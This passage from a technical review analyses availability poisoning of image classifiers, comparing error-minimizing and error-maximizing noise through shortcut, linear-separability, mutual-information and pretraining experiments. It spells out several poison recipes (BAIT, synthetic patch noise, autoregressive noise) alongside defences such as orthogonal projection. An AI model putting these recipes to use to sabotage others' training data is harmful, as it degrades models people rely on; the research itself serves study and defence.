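| Architecture | Random weights, poisoned (%) | Pretrained, poisoned (%) | Pretrained, clean (%) |
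|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.42 | 61.82 | 84.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.45 | 57.54 | 86.48 |
| VGG-11 | 16.93 | 80.90 | 88.39 |
| DenseNet-121 | 14.71 | 63.31 | 87.17 |

Pretraining recovers much of the lost accuracy, though how much varies by architecture and dataset. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55.53% accuracy with the noise, compared with 55.73% on clean data. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it reached only 37.55% with the noise, compared with 90.96% on clean data.

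The paper attributes the recovery to the pretrained weights because accuracy on poisoned data fell as it replaced more of the ResNet-18's pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones. The size of the weight changes during training is also consistent with this explanation. The weights of a randomly initialized network changed little on error-minimizing data, as one would expect if the noise quickly reduces the loss to almost nothing. A pretrained network's weights changed about as much as they did on clean data, and its test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy.

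Giving the poisoner the same pretrained weights made little difference on CIFAR-10. When error-minimizing noise was made with an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate, the ResNet-18 reached 59.84% accuracy, two points lower than before. The pretrained weights helped the poisoner more on CIFAR-100, where they lowered accuracy from 55.53% to 45.20%.

### Frozen layers as a filter

Some victims freeze part of the pretrained network and train only the rest. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on error-minimizing CIFAR-10 data. It reached 18.47% accuracy when trained from random weights, and 65.19% when fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with the early layers frozen.

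Freezing the first two of the network's four blocks gave 64.93%, while freezing the last two gave 43.15%. The early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and textures. Wang, Ni and colleagues propose that these layers act as a filter, responding strongly to the patterns of natural photographs and weakly to the noise. In the frozen early blocks, the features of a clean image and its poisoned copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a network trained from random weights, the similarity fell steadily with depth.

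To test this explanation, they pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, so those layers would learn features related to the object in the image. Accuracy on error-minimizing data rose to 72.04%, and to 80.57% with the strongest version. Freezing layers isn't essential, since the victims in *When Priors Backfire* trained every layer and still recovered much of their accuracy.

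A poisoner who knows exactly which pretrained weights the victim will use can make noise that passes through the victim's frozen layers. Wang, Ni and colleagues made error-minimizing noise with a surrogate that had the victim's weights and the same frozen early layers, and the victim's accuracy fell to 13.76%. When the victim used different pretrained weights, its accuracy was at least 45%. Poisoners rarely know which weights the victim will use, so this is mainly evidence that such noise can be made.

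### Repairs for pretrained victims

Both 2026 papers also propose poisons that don't require the victim's exact weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues keep the error-minimizing objective but also penalize differences in texture statistics between the surrogate's early features on poisoned images and a pretrained network's features on clean ones. This lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with frozen early layers from 65.19% to 32.96%.

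*When Priors Backfire* introduces BAIT, which makes class-wise noise strong enough to override what a pretrained network recognizes in the image:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

The surrogate trains on correctly labeled images, each with its own class's noise added. The poisoner then adds one class's noise to images of a different class, such as frog noise to photographs of cats, and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the cats as frogs. A pretrained ResNet-18 trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 data reached 14.40% accuracy, close to chance.

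BAIT and the class-targeted error-maximizing poison of Fowl and colleagues both push images towards a wrong class during crafting. In BAIT's released images, however, the frog pattern is on photographs of frogs, so the noise matches the label, as error-minimizing noise does. The noise in the class-targeted poison doesn't match the label, so BAIT's success isn't evidence that error-maximizing noise works on pretrained victims.

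Neither paper compares its method with the original error-maximizing poison. The only direct comparison is Hapuarachchi and Xiong's 2026 rerun, where error-minimizing noise did far more damage to a pretrained network than error-maximizing noise. The filter explanation could account for this result, because Wang, Ni and colleagues found that the frozen layers respond mainly to coarse patterns, and error-maximizing noise is finer than error-minimizing noise. But error-maximizing noise is designed to fool networks trained on natural images, so a pretrained network might respond to it strongly. Testing both original poisons on pretrained networks, with and without frozen early layers and at several learning rates, would show which effect is stronger.

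## Whether both poisons work as simple shortcuts

Error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise have opposite effects on a surrogate's loss, but a victim trained on either may fail for the same reason. A shortcut is a simple pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent or misleading at test time. For example, a network that recognizes cows by the grass behind them will fail on a cow on a beach. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argued that availability poisons in general work by creating shortcuts, whatever objective the poisoner used to make the noise.

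### Reading the label from the noise alone

To test the idea, Yu and colleagues set the photographs aside and kept only the noise. They gave each noise pattern the true label of its image, then fitted a linear model and a small two-layer network. These are the training accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Input | Linear model (%) | Two-layer network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
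| Error-maximizing noise, class-targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximizing noise, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |

Data is linearly separable if a linear model can classify it perfectly. Memorization can't explain these results, because a linear boundary can split randomly labelled points into two classes only up to about two points per dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and the training set has about sixteen images per dimension. Noise patterns from the same class must therefore have something in common, even though the poisoner computed each one for a different image.

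The surrogates in both recipes use ReLU, an activation function that makes a network piecewise linear, so the separability might have come from the surrogate. Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth Tanh function and got almost the same results, with 92.7% for untargeted noise and 100% for the other two.

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly, only for noise that a poisoner builds without gradients. They classify poisons by how the poisoner makes them, while Yu and colleagues' claim is about what the victim learns, so the two uses are compatible.

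### Noise that is only a shortcut

Both poisons could be linearly separable and still do their damage in some other way. Yu and colleagues therefore made synthetic noise that has a simple relation to the label and little else:

1. Choose a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, and scatter random points around it, one for each image.
2. Turn each point into a grid of flat 8-by-8 patches, with one patch per coordinate, and crop the grid to the size of the image.
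3. Scale the pattern down to a typical change of 6/255 per colour value and add it to an image of the same class.

A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting data reached 13.54% clean test accuracy, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean data. Making the noise took less than three seconds on a CPU, while each of the two original poisons took about an hour on a V100 graphics card.

This is evidence that a shortcut is enough to make a poison work. The recipe generates the noise without a surrogate model, a loss or photographs, so the noise can't contain adversarial features or anything else an optimizer might have found. The victim model fails because it can fit the training labels from the patches, so training does little to make it learn from the photographs.

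The synthetic noise also behaves like the original poisons when it covers only part of the training set. When 90% of the images were poisoned, adding the poisoned images to the clean 10% raised accuracy by 2.6 points for error-minimizing noise, 2.7 for error-maximizing noise and 3.1 for synthetic noise.

But linear separability alone isn't quite enough, because the pattern must also survive the victim's augmentation. When Yu and colleagues gave every pixel its own value instead of using patches, the noise was separable by construction, yet the victim's test accuracy stayed high under ordinary random crops and flips. They suggest that patches help because neighbouring pixels then have similar values, as in natural images.

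The experiment also doesn't show that both original poisons work only as shortcuts. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tested all three kinds of noise on victim models that convert their images to greyscale. Accuracy was 82.79% on synthetic data and 89.15% on error-minimizing data, but only 19.38% on class-targeted error-maximizing data. The synthetic noise therefore resembles error-minimizing noise much more closely than error-maximizing noise, probably because the first two consist of coarse patches of colour.

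### Why the noise is separable

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, explain why noise patterns computed for different images line up. They study a two-layer network with random weights,

$$f(x)=a^\top\sigma(Wx)$$

where σ is ReLU and the label y is +1 or −1. A single gradient step that raises the loss adds the noise

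$$r(x) = -c(x)\,y\,\nabla f(x), \qquad \nabla f(x)=W^\top D_x a$$

Here c(x) is a positive number, and $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which hidden units are active for the image.

If every hidden unit were active, the gradient would be $W^\top a$ for every image. The noise would then always lie along that one direction, and its sign would give the label. In reality only about half of the units are active, and the active half differs between images. Even so, the inner product of $\nabla f(x)$ and $W^\top a$ is close to 1/2, and it varies less as the network gets wider and the images get larger. The direction $-W^\top a$ therefore separates the noise for all n images with a probability of at least

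$$1-3Cn\,(e^{-c_1 d}+e^{-c_2 m})$$

where d is the number of pixel values, m is the number of hidden units, and C, c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The theorem is about noise that raises the loss, but it extends easily to noise that lowers it. Reversing the gradient step flips the sign of the noise, so the same direction still separates the two classes, but each class is now on the other side.

The proof covers a much narrower setting than either recipe uses. It requires a two-layer network, two classes, one gradient step, and a limit on the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The weights must be random, or belong to a very wide network and have changed only slightly from their initial values. The proof doesn't cover PGD, because PGD takes the sign of each gradient. The error-minimizing recipe's barely trained surrogate comes closer to these conditions than Fowl and colleagues'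 fully trained one.

In experiments with a ResNet-18 outside the conditions, a linear model fitted one-step noise perfectly throughout training when the learning rate was 0.001. It also classified noise made for test images well, so the noise has a class pattern that isn't limited to the images used for fitting. With a learning rate of 0.1, the noise became less separable as training went on, though it remained easier to classify than clean images. That decline may be why Yu and colleagues' linear model fell short of 100% on untargeted noise, which comes from a fully trained surrogate.

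A comparison of two experiments counts against separability as a measure of damage. Noise made against an adversarially trained network was substantially more separable than noise made against an ordinary one. Yet in Fowl and colleagues' tests, an error-maximizing poison made with an adversarially trained surrogate was almost useless. The experiments used different numbers of PGD steps, but Zhang and colleagues found that the number of steps had little effect on separability.

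### The same label information, different damage

Two kinds of noise can predict the label equally well and still affect a victim model differently. The following toy example doesn't come from any of the papers.

Suppose an "image" x is a pair of numbers, (0.2y, b). The label y is +1 or −1, and b is +0.3 or −0.3 at random, regardless of the label. The first number is the real content and the second is irrelevant. The poisoner may change each number by up to 0.5. The victim sets the weights w to half the difference between the two class averages, then predicts the sign of w·x. On clean data the weights are (0.2, 0), and every prediction is correct.

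The error-minimizing poisoner adds 0.5y to both numbers. The victim's weights become (0.7, 0.5), and its score on a clean image is

$$0.7(0.2y)+0.5b = 0.14y \pm 0.15$$

The irrelevant number now slightly outweighs the real content, so the prediction is wrong whenever b and y have opposite signs. Accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The error-maximizing poisoner instead subtracts 0.5y from the first number and leaves the second alone. The first number in the training data is now −0.3y, so the weights become (−0.3, 0). The score on a clean image is −0.06y, which always has the wrong sign, so accuracy is 0%.

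Both kinds of noise reveal the label, and the victim model classifies its whole training set correctly. With error-minimizing noise, the model learns a signal unrelated to the real content, while error-maximizing noise teaches it to associate real features with the wrong labels. The latter is consistent with the below-chance accuracies that Fowl and colleagues measured for their error-maximizing poison.

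The surrogate explains why the two poisoners change different numbers. A barely trained surrogate may have small positive weights on both numbers, so a gradient step changes both. A trained surrogate has the weights (0.2, 0), so a gradient step changes only the first. Trying both surrogates with both loss directions gives these accuracies on clean data:

| | Barely trained surrogate | Trained surrogate |
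|---|---|---|
| Noise lowers the loss | 50% | 100% |
| Noise raises the loss | 50% | 0% |

In this example, the loss direction matters only if the surrogate has finished training. Lowering the loss with a trained surrogate strengthens the real content, which does no harm. The closest real case is hypocritical perturbations, which use a trained surrogate and were a weak poison in *APBench*. They still did some harm, which shows the limits of the example, since a deep network has many more features it can learn instead of the real content. The results also depend on the numbers chosen. If b were ±0.2, the error-minimizing victim would classify every clean image correctly, but the error-maximizing victim would still get every one wrong.

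### Shortcuts that are not linear

Yu and colleagues' explanation predicts that an effective poison will have linearly separable noise. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, introduced a poison that breaks this rule. Each class has its own formula for computing a pixel's noise from the noise of its neighbours:

$$\delta_t=\beta_1\delta_{t-1}+\beta_2\delta_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8\delta_{t-8}$$

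The poisoner makes the noise for an image as follows:

1. Fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers.
2. Slide a 3-by-3 window across the image. At each position, compute the last value in the window from the other eight.
3. Discard the random rows and columns, scale the noise down and add it to the image.

Each colour channel has its own eight coefficients. The starting numbers are random, so two images of the same class get different noise generated by the same formula.

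A linear model gives each pixel a fixed weight, so it can't easily capture how neighbouring pixels relate. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear model classified only 39.58% of these noise patterns correctly, compared with 53.88% of clean images. The poison still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%, so a poison can work without being linearly separable.

Unlike the usual budget, this one limits the total size of the noise. The typical change is about 4.6/255 per colour value, but individual pixels can change by more than 8/255.

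Autoregressive noise is still a simple pattern for a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each formula has a matching filter, made from its eight coefficients and −1, that outputs exactly zero on noise from that formula. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used these filters to set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly without training.

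The counterexample shows that not every poison is a linear shortcut, but every poison could still be a shortcut of some kind. It is neither error-minimizing nor error-maximizing, so it doesn't by itself show that those two types work differently.

### Finding the noise inside the photographs

A victim trains on images with the noise added, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also fitted linear models to the poisoned images. Here the two poisons no longer gave similar results. The linear model classified 100% of error-minimizing images correctly but only 62.40% of class-targeted error-maximizing ones, compared with 53.94% of clean images. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), Zhu and colleagues measured 99.37%, 56.96% and 47.99%, respectively. A linear model can easily use error-minimizing noise to classify the photographs, but error-maximizing noise raises its accuracy by only eight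 or nine points.

The same difference appears when simple networks are the victims. Zhu and colleagues trained several architectures on each poison and measured these clean test accuracies:

| Victim | Clean data (%) | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) | Autoregressive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, fully connected | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 56.75 |
| Three-layer, fully connected | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 62.02 |
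| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 73.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 17.41 |

Error-maximizing noise hardly affects the fully connected networks, even though a linear model can separate most of it without the photographs. Error-minimizing noise harms all four victim models. A convolutional network probably detects fine-grained noise more easily because it applies the same filter everywhere, while a fully connected network has to learn the pattern separately at each position.

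This is the best evidence here against treating the two poisons as the same shortcut. Both contain a pattern that predicts the label, but only some architectures can use the one in error-maximizing noise. The loss direction may not cause this difference, since the surrogate's training also affects how fine the noise is.

Another test shows that the victim doesn't always use separable noise by itself as a shortcut. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* adds noise patterns to unrelated images and checks whether a trained victim predicts the label that belongs to the noise. The victim did so about 94% of the time for Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, and the paper also reports relatively high accuracy for ordinary error-minimizing noise. For robust error-minimizing noise, the victim predicted the noise's label only about 18% of the time.

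A linear model given only the noise can separate robust error-minimizing noise perfectly, but the victim model may rely on a combination of noise and image content that is destroyed when the noise is moved to another image. So even some error-minimizing poisons don't give the victim a pattern that works independently of the photograph.

### Removing the linear part of a poison

If a poison works through a linear shortcut, removing the shortcut should make the data useful again. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this with a method they call orthogonal projection:

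1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix W with ten columns, one direction in pixel space for each class.
2. Use QR decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find ten perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space. These are the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Remove the part of each image that lies along those directions. For an image x, the result is $x_r=(I-QQ^\top)x$.
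4. Train an ordinary network on the resulting images.

The method removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If the linear classifier has learned the noise, this removes the noise. If it has learned image content instead, the method removes some of that content and leaves the noise.

These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18:

| Training data | No defence (%) | Orthogonal projection (%) |
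|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| Robust error-minimizing, sample-wise | 26.86 | 25.83 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 7.96 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 13.03 |
| Synthetic, from Yu and colleagues | 25.75 | 87.99 |

Projection recovers about 41 points of accuracy on sample-wise error-minimizing data but only about seven on error-maximizing data. It doesn't work at all on robust error-minimizing noise, which also lowers the loss, so projection doesn't cleanly separate the two families.

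Projection depends on the linear classifier finding the noise in the photographs. On error-maximizing and robust error-minimizing data, the classifier learned weights that looked much like those it learns from clean images, so projection mostly removed real content. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that the noise in these datasets is too varied for a linear classifier to find.

The gap also depends on the victim model and the dataset. With projection, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 reached 60.15% accuracy on error-minimizing data and 41.49% on error-maximizing data. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 28.44% and 25.24%, a gap of only 3.2 percentage points.

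On CIFAR-100, projection removes a hundred dimensions, one for each class, and lowers accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78% even when the training data is clean. Models trained on either poison come close to that lower figure after projection. Low accuracy after projection can therefore mean either that the noise is still there or that the method has removed too much of the photographs.

Zhu and colleagues' rerun gave similar results for most of the error-minimizing poisons, with 71.70% for the ordinary version and 29.61% for the robust one. But they report 84.69% for autoregressive noise, against 13.03% in the original test. Neither paper explains this difference. If the higher figure is right, projection can undo some poisons whose noise isn't linearly separable, which would make it a poor test for linear shortcuts.

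### The mutual information account

Zhu and colleagues argue that linear separability can't explain why poisons work, and they propose a replacement meant to cover both families as well as autoregressive noise. Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. If Z is a clean image's features in the trained network and Z′ is the features of its poisoned copy, the mutual information is

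$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z,Z')}{p(Z)\,p(Z')}\right]$$

It is zero when the two sets of features are independent. The claim is that an effective poison lowers this quantity, so what the network learns from poisoned images is less related to clean ones.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions. Zhu and colleagues therefore reduced the features to single numbers with 2,000 random projections, estimated the mutual information of each pair of numbers with a histogram, and averaged the results. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they found:

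| Training data | Test accuracy (%) | Mutual information | Drop from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 0.7122 | – |
| Random noise | 94.11 | 0.6747 | 0.0375 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.17 | 0.6400 | 0.0722 |
| Error-maximizing | 11.21 | 0.5871 | 0.1251 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 0.5622 | 0.1500 |

Across all the poisons tested, the drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy. The correlation was only 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise and 0.28 for that of the poisoned images. Mutual information therefore tracks damage much better than linear separability does, although the comparison covers only about ten datasets.

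The absolute mutual information values are less certain than their ranking. The histograms have 100 bins for each number, giving 10,000 cells for each pair, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. Sparse histograms tend to overestimate mutual information. Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with three other estimators and found different values but the same general trend.

They also tested the idea by changing the poisons. While crafting the noise, they used a second network to estimate the mutual information and adjusted the noise to reduce that estimate. Accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62% for error-minimizing noise and from 11.21% to 10.01% for error-maximizing noise. This is better evidence than a correlation because the basic recipe stays the same.

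The same experiment shows that mutual information doesn't fully account for the difference between the families. The modified error-minimizing poison lowered mutual information more than the original error-maximizing poison did (0.1786 compared with 0.1251), but it left the victim with higher accuracy (15.62% compared with 11.21%).

Adversarial training brought accuracy on error-minimizing data to within 0.53 points of clean training, but the drop in mutual information was 0.0731, almost the same as without it. Zhu and colleagues point out that random noise caused a similar drop under adversarial training, where its effect rose to 0.0524. So here, also, the size of the drop means little without a comparison to harmless noise in the same kind of network.

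The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Under several assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$E_{\text{clean}}\le E_{\text{poisoned}}+4\,\big(H(Y)-I(Z,Z')\big)+\tfrac12\,d(Z,Z')$$

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error on clean data. This limit depends on the error on poisoned data, the mutual information, the fixed entropy H(Y) of the labels, and a distance between the clean and poisoned features. Lower mutual information raises the limit, so the theorem allows a high clean error but doesn't guarantee one.

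The limit may also be too loose to matter. With ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2. The measured values of mutual information are averages over random projections, so strictly they can't go into the formula. Using them anyway would make the right side more than 6 even for clean data, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

The proof also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that poisoning adds an independent Gaussian shift. Zhu and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that normalization layers tend to make features more evenly spread. But both original methods compute noise from the image itself, so the shift is probably not independent of the image's features in either case.

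The toy example shows that a poison can work without any loss of mutual information. The error-maximizing poison changes every clean pair (0.2y, b) to (−0.3y, b), and anyone who knows this rule can recover the original exactly. The linear victim uses the two numbers directly as its features, so the mutual information between clean and poisoned features is as high as it would be without poisoning. The victim's accuracy is still 0%, because the poison reverses the relation between the first number and the label.

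## What networks learn from each poison

Huang and colleagues argued that error-minimizing noise leaves a network "nothing" to learn from an image, while Fowl and colleagues argued that error-maximizing noise teaches it real features of the wrong class. If both are right, networks trained on the two poisons should learn different things, even if they fail equally badly on clean images.

### "Nothing" to learn

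A new network does have something to learn from error-minimizing noise, so "nothing to learn" can't be literally true. The noise lowers the surrogate's loss, but a victim with random weights gives all ten classes roughly equal probability, so its loss starts near ln 10, or about 2.3, with or without the noise. The victim lowers that loss by learning the noise. Its loss is close to zero only after that, and further training then does little to make it learn the content of the photographs.

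Huang and colleagues partly give this explanation, since their stated aim is to make the network learn a strong correlation between the noise and the labels. But they apply it only to class-wise noise. They argue that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, and that the network ignores those images because their error is low.

Later measurements count against that distinction. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* computed the cosine similarity between pairs of sample-wise noise patterns. The average for error-minimizing noise was 0.123 within a class and 0.002 between classes, compared with 0.025 and 0.004 for error-maximizing noise. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise therefore contains a hidden class-wise component, which is much stronger than the one in error-maximizing noise.

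### Features that people can't see

The explanation of error-maximizing noise comes from research on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced such examples to non-robust features, which people don't notice. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]>0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

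where δ is any perturbation within the budget.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the features in adversarial perturbations are useful by themselves. It did this by perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image until a trained network took it for another class, then giving it that class's label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly when the target classes were random. Accuracy was 43.7% when each class had one fixed target, which is harder because the visible content then consistently predicts the wrong label.

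Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that this result already implies a poison. Write $x^{\to c}$ for an image perturbed towards class c, and let g be the fixed permutation of the classes. The experiment shows that

$$\text{training on } \big(x^{\to g(y)},\,g(y)\big)\ \text{ teaches the network to map } x \text{ to } y.$$

The names of the classes mean nothing to the network, so the poisoner can rename them all by undoing g:

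$$\text{training on } \big(x^{\to g(y)},\,y\big)\ \text{ teaches the network to map } x \text{ to } g^{-1}(y).$$

The second training set has correct labels and is the class-targeted poison that Fowl and colleagues published two years later. The renaming can be used to predict which mistakes networks trained on this set will make.

### Noise without transferable features

Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no features that a new network can use. His method pushes an image towards the wrong class for one network, f, while keeping the right answer for ten others, $f_i$:

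$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}_i\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

At a budget of 8/255, these images fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary ten-step PGD images fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then trained networks on both sets, relabelled with the target classes:

| Noise | Clean images given their true label (%) | Clean images given the shifted label (%) |
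|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5 | 75.9 |

By the renaming argument, the figures in the last column predict the victim's accuracy on clean images when the original labels are restored. The noise that doesn't transfer would be a weak poison, leaving accuracy near 76%, and ten-step PGD would leave it near 40%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested ten-step poisons in 2022 and did find them weak. With few steps, the victim still learns a lot from the visible photograph, and more steps presumably strengthen the hidden features until the victim learns mainly from them.

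Researchers still disagree about whether these patterns count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as natural image features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps a separate category of "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. For the poison to work, separately trained networks must pick up the same patterns, whether or not they count as features.

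### Mistakes that follow the surrogate

Fowl and colleagues first checked that their victim networks fit the poisoned data. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. The clean originals are therefore adversarial examples for the network, since each lies within 8/255 of an image it classifies correctly. The high training accuracy rules out the explanation that error-maximizing noise prevents the network from training. Networks trained with error-minimizing noise also do almost perfectly with the noise and badly without it, so these results don't distinguish the two types of poison.

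In the class-targeted poison, the cat images carry frog-like noise. If that noise contains real frog features, the victim should call clean frogs cats. Fowl and colleagues compared the victim's predictions on clean test images with the surrogate's predictions on the poisoned images and found that the two networks confused the same pairs of classes.

A network that had merely failed to learn about frogs would be unlikely to label them specifically as cats. In the bird experiment with error-minimizing noise, by contrast, the victim network spread its labels for birds among the other classes.

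### Relabelling the poisons

Fowl and colleagues then gave each poisoned image the label that the surrogate assigned to it after the attack, and trained new victims on the result. They used either the surrogate's top choice (one-hot labels) or its full set of class probabilities (soft labels). As a control, they did the same with SVHN's house numbers, labelled by the CIFAR-10 surrogate. These are the accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images:

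| Victim | True labels (%) | Surrogate's labels, one-hot (%) | Surrogate's labels, soft (%) | SVHN control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 10.98 | 74.95 | 75.88 | 31.13 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.25 | 78.98 | 75.69 | 30.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.03 | 77.72 | 73.57 | 40.71 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.16 | 78.55 | 70.26 | 40.31 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.11 | 74.33 | 69.46 | 34.18 |

The first three columns of results use the same images with different labels. Changing the labels alone raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 72 points, so the poisoned images must contain a great deal of information about clean ones. Victims can't use this as a defence because they would need the surrogate, and whoever has the surrogate probably has clean data too.

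This test uses the untargeted poison, so it shows something the confusion pattern can't. Relabelling a class-targeted poison only renames the classes, but the untargeted attack can push two cat images towards different classes, and relabelling then gives them different labels.

The recovery is also larger than the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reached with random targets, but their noise was weaker. They limited the total change per image to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows about 1.74.

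The SVHN control answers an objection that Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised against the original experiment. The labels come from a trained network, so they may carry information that the network learned, regardless of what the images contain. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained on these unperturbed images, with the first network's incorrect predictions as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

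Leakage explains part of the recovery in Fowl's test, since in the control the ResNet-18 scores about 20 points above chance and the GoogLeNet about 31. Roughly 37 to 49 points remain unexplained, depending on the architecture. The control may understate leakage, though, because house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 images and may reveal less of the surrogate than photographs of animals would.

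Nakkiran's non-transferring images are a tighter control. They are CIFAR-10 photographs that the attacked network almost always classifies as their new labels, yet training on them gave only 2.5% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues used this result in their reply to Wallace. They also argued that a half-trained network's errors reflect real features, such as a green background that makes a horse look like a frog.

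Faint visible cues may also contribute to the recovery. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version of the experiment. Such cues could also raise the accuracy of networks trained on the relabelled untargeted poison. They are less likely to explain the class-targeted confusions, because the visible content of every image pushes the network away from those errors.

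### Learning cats from aeroplanes

Fowl and colleagues also relabelled the class-targeted poison and then removed every photograph of a cat. Under their permutation, the only images labelled "cat" were photographs of aeroplanes with cat-like noise, but the network still learned to recognize clean cats.

Removing the cat photographs also removed the frog-like noise that the poisoner had added to them. The network then failed on clean frogs and tended to label them as trucks, the label it had seen on frog photographs with truck-like noise. A network trained on an error-maximizing poison evidently learns from the visible objects as well as the hidden features, but relies more on the hidden features when both are present.

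### Why error-minimizing noise has no matching test

The same relabelling procedure changes almost no labels in an error-minimizing poison, because by the end of crafting the surrogate gives nearly every noisy image its true label. The victim effectively trains on the "corrected" labels from the start, yet it reaches only about 20% accuracy on clean images.

An error-maximizing poison becomes useful training data when given different labels, while error-minimizing noise already matches the labels and does little to help the network classify clean images. This difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that error-minimizing noise contains no real features. The noise on dog images, for example, could exaggerate a few real dog features so much that the network never learns the others, which is close to what Tao and colleagues' simplified model predicts.

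A better counterpart would put dog noise on photographs of other classes, label them all "dog", and train a new network. Accuracy well above chance on clean images would show that the noise contains real dog features. No one seems to have published this experiment.

### Retraining the last layer

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran a test that works on both poisons, in which they gave the poisoned network a new last layer. ResNet-18, for example, turns an image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to compute a score for each class. If the poison has only connected good features to the wrong classes, a new last layer should repair the network. A new last layer can also rename the classes, so the test includes relabelling as a special case.

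The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the poisoned data for 60 epochs and save its weights after each one.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer, by logistic regression, to the features of 5,000 clean training images.
4. Measure accuracy on the clean test set and report the best of the saved epochs.

An untrained network with a new last layer provides the baseline, because even random features carry some information. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

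| Training data | ResNet-18 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |

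After training on error-maximizing data, the ResNet-18's features score 34 points higher than random features. After training on sample-wise error-minimizing data, they score less than four points higher than random features, and after training on class-wise error-minimizing data, they score slightly lower.

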